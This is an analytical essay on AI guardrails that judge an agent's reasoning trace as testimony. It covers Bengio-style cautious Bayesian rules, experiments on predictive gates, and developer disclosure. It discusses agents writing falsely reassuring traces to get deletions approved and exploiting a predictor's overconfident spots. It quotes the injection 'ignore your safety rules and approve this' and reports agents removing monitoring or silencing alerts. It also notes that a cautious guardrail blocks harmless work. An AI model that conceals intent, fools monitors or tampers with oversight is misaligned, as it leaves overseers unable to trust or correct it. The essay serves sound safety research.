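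The guardrail should therefore give more weight to text that the action depends on. Researchers can test for this dependence with a version of the filler test, by removing the remark about the backup. If the agent still proposes the deletion, the remark may be there only for the reader, although an honest agent may also mention a backup that didn't affect its decision.

How hard it is to lie in the trace also depends on the agent's abilities. GPT-6 Astra, which can solve fairly long problems without writing anything down, could perhaps keep a complicated false story in its trace while doing the real work internally. As models do more of their thinking without text, more of each trace becomes easy to falsify. Even when lying makes the task harder, it is worthwhile for the agent if it gains enough from approval.

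### Sorting the text

A guardrail that follows this approach first has to sort its input into facts and testimony. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for contextualisation but give no algorithm that meets them.

An agent's working record is hard to sort into fact and testimony. Suppose a command prints "backup completed" from a status file. Program output counts as a factual observation, so it is a fact that the command printed those words. But whether the backup was completed depends on the word of whoever wrote the file, which may have been the agent an hour earlier. If so, a guardrail that records the backup as a fact is treating the agent's own testimony as fact. A trace also mixes the agent's statements with text it has copied, sometimes inaccurately, from users, web pages and tools.

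The authors' process conservatively treats a statement as a communication act unless it is a measurement, a computation or a proof. They expect some errors to remain, and want the system to flag suspicious observations and to become less certain or abstain when it cannot rely on them. This default would handle the status file correctly only if the process looked past the command to who wrote the text.

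The 2026 paper's guarantees depend on a predictor that learned the difference between fact and testimony from the start of its training. For its early guardrails, LawZero plans to fine-tune existing language models instead. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this would lose the mathematical guarantees but might still work well in practice. An existing model has learned from text in which claims and facts look alike, so it may not treat a sentence as testimony just because the sentence is labelled that way.

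Developers can check fairly easily whether a guardrail treats the agent's reasoning as fact or as testimony. Bengio and colleagues propose tests with pairs of inputs that differ only in whether a statement appears as a fact or as something a source said. For example, developers could show the guardrail the same deletion twice, once with "the directory has a backup" and once with "the agent wrote that the directory has a backup". If its harm estimate is equally low both times, it is treating testimony as fact, even if the reasoning is labelled as testimony.

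### Learning how far to trust an agent

The testimony calculation requires an estimate of the agent's reliability. Bengio and colleagues say that each communication act includes details of its source, so the predictor can learn to weight sources by their record. This works for an agent's ordinary mistakes, because operators can check thousands of its claims about backups and count how many were true.

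Deliberate concealment is much rarer, and few cases are confirmed. In the concealment model, the guardrail's decision depends on how often harmful actions come with clean traces. That rate is 40% without concealment, and the decision changes at 48%. Measuring the rate with a margin of error equal to that eight-point gap would take about 150 confirmed harmful actions. Anthropic's test set of dangerous actions for its coding classifier had 52, which would give a margin of about 13 points.

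Researchers would also have to find these cases without relying on the traces, because searching the traces would mostly turn up agents that had written openly. Artificial tests can supply more examples of concealment, but they don't show how often it happens in real work.

The record may also be out of date when a new model arrives. The 2026 design assumes that future events have the same mechanisms as similar past events. That is sensible for physics but less so for an AI model's writing habits, since Astra has much more control over its reasoning than its predecessor did. The design's proponents would say that a good predictor should be unsure about an agent it has little data on, and that this should make the guardrail more cautious. If the trace is clean, a more cautious guardrail should keep its estimate closer to the one it would have made from the action alone.

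A predictor can learn to discount an agent's reasoning only if its hypotheses include some in which that reasoning is misleading. An earlier mathematical limit on harm by Bengio and collaborators holds only if the true theory of the world is among the predictor's hypotheses and starts with a probability above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted on an online forum, points out that otherwise the result guarantees nothing, not even approximately.

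Likewise, a guardrail that considers only honest agents and careless ones will never conclude that an agent is lying, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. The 2026 paper still assumes that a correct model is among the hypotheses. It argues that this is plausible because the hypotheses can use ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. It is certainly enough to express "this agent is lying to get its deletion approved". However, the Explainer proposes only a small set of explanations for each question, so a guardrail with limited computing time could still miss that one.

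### An agent that tries to fool the predictor

Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries and prompt injection from their guarantees, but they expect contextualisation to help. If an agent's trace contains "ignore your safety rules and approve this", the predictor should treat it as a record of what the agent wrote, and so as a reason for suspicion, rather than as an instruction to obey. They add that this doesn't rule out attacks on the training data or the contextualisation process.

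Contextualisation helps less against a lie that is simply convincing. The predictor correctly records that the agent wrote a detailed account of its backup checks, but it must then judge how often such accounts are true, and a neural network will get some of these judgements wrong. The paper argues that enough training makes confident mistakes rare on the questions the predictor normally receives, but concedes that the predictor may still be overconfident on some questions. An agent that looks for those questions can cause the predictor to receive them often.

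In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio called a completely adversarial scenario "hopeless", because there will always be some way past an imperfect guardrail. He said the predictor can also estimate how reliable its answer is, and the guardrail can refuse an action when that reliability is low. He added that a developer who trains both the agent and the guardrail can avoid optimising the agent in areas where the guardrail is uncertain.

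The first of these replies helps only if the predictor detects that a case is unfamiliar, and a skilful lie would look familiar. Joint training is promising for an agent that LawZero builds itself. But LawZero's first product is meant to attach to other companies' models, and LawZero won't control how those companies train them.

### What the predictor itself might not say

The guardrail's own answers may also fail to reflect what it has learned, for instance because it learned to answer as a person would. It might pick up signs that an agent is lying and still give a low harm estimate. Researchers call the task of getting at this knowledge eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

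The design addresses this by letting operators ask about the world directly. If they ask "Is there a backup?" in the factual form, they get the predictor's own probability that a backup exists, whereas the communication form would only give them a prediction of what somebody would say. The predictor's latent variables are also sentences in ordinary language, so operators can read the explanation behind an estimate. According to a summary of Bengio's talk, his proposed predictor may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

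The authors accept that this solves ELK only in part, because the network could hold beliefs that it cannot express in sentences. They say their safety argument doesn't need a full solution, because it concerns severe harms that the predictor could bring about only through many estimates that are wrong in the same direction. They argue that predictors with this pattern of errors are extremely rare, and that nothing in training selects for them.

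However, the reply doesn't cover the backup case, where one low estimate is enough to lose the customer records. The paper explicitly leaves out harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. An outside agent could also coordinate the predictor's mistakes. If the agent discovered a kind of reassurance that the predictor overrates, it could use that reassurance in every trace, and the guardrail would keep making the same mistake without having any hidden aim.

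## How should the reasoning change the decision to allow or block?

A guardrail may never determine whether an agent is candid, but it still has to allow or block the deletion. It can average over the possibilities, as in the testimony calculation, or act as if the worst plausible one were true.

### The cautious rule

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out the second approach mathematically. The guardrail considers several theories of the world, one of which is correct, but it doesn't know which. If it goes by what most of the theories predict, it may miss a danger that the correct one predicts. If it instead uses the highest estimate of harm from any theory, it cannot underestimate the danger, because the correct theory is among those it considered.

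A guardrail that followed every far-fetched theory would block everything. The rule therefore ranks the theories by their probability given the data, and keeps only the plausible ones:

*keep theory n if P(theory n | data) ≥ α × [P(theory 1 | data) + … + P(theory n | data)]*

*block the action if the highest P(harm | action, theory, data) among the kept theories is above the threshold*

The number α lies between 0 and 1. A smaller α keeps more theories and makes the guardrail more cautious. At 1, the guardrail keeps only the most probable theory.

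Under this bound, if α < δ × P(true theory), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate, for any action at any time. P(true theory) is the probability the guardrail assigned to the true theory before seeing any data, and δ is the chance of failure operators accept.

In the proof, the true theory generates the data, so the data seldom make that theory look implausible. The chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never falls that low, the guardrail always keeps the true theory, so the highest estimate among the theories it keeps is at least the true theory's own.

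The world may change over time, as long as the true theory describes how. But the guardrail must calculate its probabilities exactly, and the true theory must be among the hypotheses. Critics of Bengio's approach have questioned this last condition.

The starting probability is also a problem. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, suggests roughly halving it for every extra bit needed to write a theory down. A theory of only 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, would start at about one in a million. For 95% confidence, the guardrail would have to keep any theory with more than about one twenty-millionth of the total probability. Some of those theories would probably predict disaster from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that simple theories may fit even a very large dataset and yet classify harmless actions as harmful.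 They list limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. An agent learned from each payout which levers paid best, but a payout above a certain level blew up the machine and ended the game. The levers the agent favored most were therefore also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 games of at most 25 pulls each.

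When α was close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every pull, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few pulls and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average estimate, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. The cautious rule therefore had no clear advantage over averaging in this game.

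Even a guardrail given the true payouts did badly with a 10% threshold. If every pull carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is about 93%. Risk accumulates the same way over an agent's actions, so with a 1% threshold, 25 actions each just within the limit carry a combined risk of about 22%.

### The rule after a clean trace

Bengio and colleagues do not apply their rule to reasoning traces. A hypothesis like "this agent conceals" is also only part of a theory of the world, and they have not yet derived bounds for partial theories. A guardrail can still use the rule to help decide whether to allow or block an action, but without the guarantee.

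Take the earlier example, in which 2% of actions are harmful and a guardrail reads a clean trace. Suppose it has two hypotheses about agents of this kind:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Harm estimate after a clean trace |
|---|---|---|
| Candid: harmful agents write suspicious traces 60% of the time | 90% | 0.83% |
| Concealing: harmful agents write traces as clean as anyone's | 10% | 2% |

The average is 0.9 × 0.83% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 0.95%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold allows the action. If α is 0.1 or less, the cautious rule keeps the concealment hypothesis, uses the 2%, and blocks the action.

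Among 10,000 such actions, the cautious rule blocks all 9,506 that are harmless and have clean traces. It also stops harmful actions with clean traces, but only 80 if the agents are candid, or 194 if they conceal.

A 1% threshold implies that one harmful action is as bad as 99 needless blocks. On that scale, blocking the clean traces leaves the operators 1,586 units worse off than allowing them if the agents are candid, and 9,700 units better off if the agents conceal. Blocking is therefore the better choice only if the probability of concealment is above about 14%, the same break-even point as in the concealment model. At 10%, allowing the traces is slightly better on average, but an operator might still block them because the 10% is only a guess.

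However, the cautious rule doesn't compare the premium with the benefit. With α at 0.005, it would block these actions even if the probability of concealment were 1%, when the premium would be about 16 times the benefit.

Bengio and colleagues also give a version of the rule for independent observations from an unchanging source. It multiplies each theory's probability by its harm estimate, then uses the harm estimate from the theory with the highest product. Here the products are about 0.75% for the candid theory and 0.2% for the concealment theory, so the guardrail would use the candid theory's estimate and allow the action. This version's guarantee holds only once there is enough data for the true theory to dominate, and a new model may replace the agent before then.

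### Four ways to use the reasoning

A guardrail could ignore the reasoning, trust it, let it raise the harm estimate but never lower it, or weight it by how reliable the agent seems. To compare these policies, add 20,000 safer actions, of which 0.5% are harmful, to the 10,000 riskier ones. The traces follow the same pattern as before and the threshold is still 1%. (The comparison is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.)

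| Policy | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions allowed if agents are candid | Harmful actions allowed if agents conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the reasoning | 9,800 | 100 | 100 |
| Trust it | 891 | 120 | 291 |
| Let it raise the estimate but never lower it | 10,397 | 40 | 97 |
| Weight it, with a 10% chance of concealment | 891 | 120 | 291 |
| Weight it, with a 20% chance of concealment | 10,397 | 40 | 97 |

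A guardrail that ignores the reasoning blocks all the riskier actions and allows all the safer ones. If the reasoning can raise its estimate of harm, the guardrail also blocks safer-looking actions that come with suspicious reasoning. If a needless block counts as one unit of loss and an allowed harmful action counts as 99, this change reduces the total loss by about 5,300 units when the agents are candid and increases it by only 300 when they conceal. These results make a strong case for at least letting the reasoning count against an action.

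It is harder to decide whether the reasoning should count in an action's favour. Trusting it gives the lowest total loss if the agents are candid and the highest if they conceal. The weighted policy gives the same decisions as trusting the reasoning when the chance of concealment is 10%, and the same decisions as the raise-only policy when it is 20%. Whether about 9,500 harmless actions are allowed or blocked therefore depends on the chance of concealment, which nobody has measured well.

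Applying the cautious rule to these two hypotheses gives the raise-only policy. After a clean trace, the higher estimate of harm is the one for a concealing agent, which the trace leaves unchanged. After a suspicious trace, the higher estimate is the one for a candid agent, which the trace raises.

A guardrail that lets the chain of thought raise its estimate of harm, but never lower it, should not report its estimates as calibrated probabilities. Its estimates for the riskier actions average about 3.1%, although only 2% of those actions are harmful. However, if a developer trains an agent with this guardrail switched on, the agent has no reason to write false reassurances, though it still gains by leaving incriminating thoughts out of its chain of thought.

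With a raise-only policy, an agent can't get a harmless deletion approved by writing something reassuring. The guardrail needs another way to lower its estimate of harm, and the most obvious is to check whether what the agent wrote is true.

### Checking a claim instead of weighing it

Many of the statements in a trace are about things that other systems record. Here are some that the agent in the server example might make:

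| Claim in the trace | Where the guardrail can check it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I listed the backups" | The tool log | The agent listed the wrong ones |
| "The directory has a backup" | The backup system | The same command would destroy the backup |
| "The user approved this" | The user's messages | The approval covered a different directory |
| "The script only deletes log files" | A test run on a copy of the server | The live server differs from the copy |
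| "I will leave the backup alone" | Nowhere yet | The agent changes course, or never meant it |

When the guardrail checks a claim itself, it doesn't have to rely on the agent's honesty, because the evidence would be the same whoever made the claim. Suppose, as before, that 75% of such directories have backups, and that deletion has a 0.1% chance of causing harm with a backup and a 10% chance without one. The guardrail queries the backup system directly, and the answer is right 99% of the time. If the answer is that a backup exists, the probability of a backup is about 99.7% and the harm estimate is 0.13%.

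Before the check, the estimated probability of harm was 1.09% if an ordinary agent wrote that a backup existed, and 2.6% if the agent would have written that whether or not one did. After the check, the estimates are 0.11% and 0.13%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold can allow the deletion without deciding which kind of agent it has.

The trace is still useful here because it suggests what to check. But the guardrail's question should come from the harm that the operators want to avoid, rather than from the agent. For example, it could be "Could we restore these records after this command has run?" An agent can direct attention to a true statement that doesn't answer that question, such as the existence of a backup at PocketOS.

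Checks also can't reveal an agent's purpose. If the agent may be trying to destroy the records, a confirmed backup lowers the risk from this deletion, but the guardrail should monitor what the agent does to the backup next.

The agent must not be able to tamper with the records. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when somebody records it. As long as the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well, so a guardrail cannot learn which one is right. With a small enough α, the cautious rule will very probably keep both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. The October incidents at OpenAI, in which agents removed monitoring or silenced its alerts, suggest such tampering is a practical concern.

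### When a prediction does not make the agent safer

Even a correct estimate prevents harm only if it changes what the agent does. In November 2026, Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this step in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using a language model to predict the consequences of an agent's proposed action. They compared agents with no predictions, agents that could choose to consult the predictor, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate based on the predictions. When the gate blocked an action, the agent received feedback and could propose another.

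The researchers tested four models on office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks. In the main comparison, the same model acted as agent and predictor. The table shows the results without predictions and with the gate:

| Model | Safety score, digital tasks | Task completion score, digital tasks | Tasks completed safely, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
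| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate raised the safety score of every model on the digital tasks, though it used about six times as many tokens. On the household tasks, only Gemini clearly improved. Some of the smaller differences there may be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never used its option to consult the predictor on household tasks, yet its rate of safe completion was 5.5 points lower than without the option.

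Optional predictions helped less. On the digital tasks, they lowered the safety score for two of the four models. In one case, an agent asked the predictor about a compliance report it was about to file. The predictor found no violation and gave a risk of zero, so the agent filed the report, but the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. An agent's trace can falsely reassure a guardrail, and this case shows that sharing the guardrail's low estimates can also falsely reassure the agent.

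Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded runs and found that a model could have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the risky actions. Several models caught far fewer risks when they had to look beyond the current action. A guardrail with this weakness could miss a harmful plan that starts with a harmless step.

The researchers altered the gate's feedback in five ways to test whether agents used the content of the predictions. They removed the explanation, replaced it with irrelevant text, replaced it with filler of similar length, damaged its key words, or reversed the whole prediction so that risky actions looked safe and safe ones looked risky. With irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. With reversed predictions, its safety score rose to 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7.

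Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety can improve even if the agent doesn't use the predictions faithfully. However, in every alteration except the reversal, the gate kept the original judgement of whether the action was risky. It could still stop a dangerous action when the explanation was nonsense, so these results are mostly about the value of explaining a block. An operator who looked only at the safety score would have preferred the guardrail with deliberately reversed predictions, but its agents probably scored well on safety because they got so little done.

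The researchers also replaced the predictions with observed results by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. This is the strongest kind of check in the table of claims, but it hardly changed the safety scores for Qwen and GLM. Gemini's score was 82.4 with this feedback, compared with 72.2 with ordinary predictions. Verifying one action doesn't ensure that the next one is safe, and a test run can reveal only the violations that the available safety checks cover.

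One household case shows how a risk estimate can fall without the danger changing. An agent wanted to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulation didn't allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the predictor estimated the risk at 0.45, on the grounds that careful pouring would make the hazard manageable. Because that was below the threshold of 0.7, the gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check. After blocking an action, a guardrail should therefore lower its estimate only if it can verify what has changed since.

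### What developers could disclose

To decide how much weight to give an agent's reasoning, operators need to know how often its traces mislead a monitor, which the developer can usually measure best. Davies and Bearman chose their five indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored on qualities such as how informative they were and whether outsiders could verify them. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all fully report how much monitoring improves when the monitor can read the reasoning, but only partly report the other four indicators. Each company also uses its own tests, so operators can't easily compare the results.

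The detection indicator, which is the monitor's miss rate in standard test scenarios, would contribute most directly to the weight given to the reasoning. Davies and Bearman want developers to explain how the tested monitor differs from the one in use. A guardrail would also need the monitor's false alarm rate on ordinary work, which this indicator doesn't include.

To measure how much reading the trace helps, Davies and Bearman ask for results with actions alone, reasoning alone and both, broken down by type of threat. At least one scenario should contain biased reasoning, in which the agent argues that a forbidden action is allowed. If a monitor does worse in that scenario when it sees the reasoning, as the UK institute's monitor did in its simulation, operators should be reluctant to let that kind of argument lower a harm estimate.

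They also recommend that developers report controllability and examine whether models with more control over their reasoning are more likely to use it in adversarial settings. The second question matters more for a guardrail, because the weight it should give the reasoning depends on how many harmful agents actually conceal their intent. Controllability also varies between developers' models. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control than an earlier Gemini model after adjusting for trace length, whereas GPT-6 Astra had far more than its predecessors. An operator who uses agents from several companies should therefore weight each model's reasoning separately.

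The most direct evidence would be a record of real incidents in which an agent got past a monitor. Davies and Bearman scored this indicator 18 out of 25, one point below the test-based detection rate they chose instead. They note that aviation and the nuclear industry offer precedents for such reporting, but expect AI developers to resist it. Incident reports would miss cases that nobody discovered, but they would include agents that concealed something without a researcher asking them to, behavior that the published tests have hardly measured.
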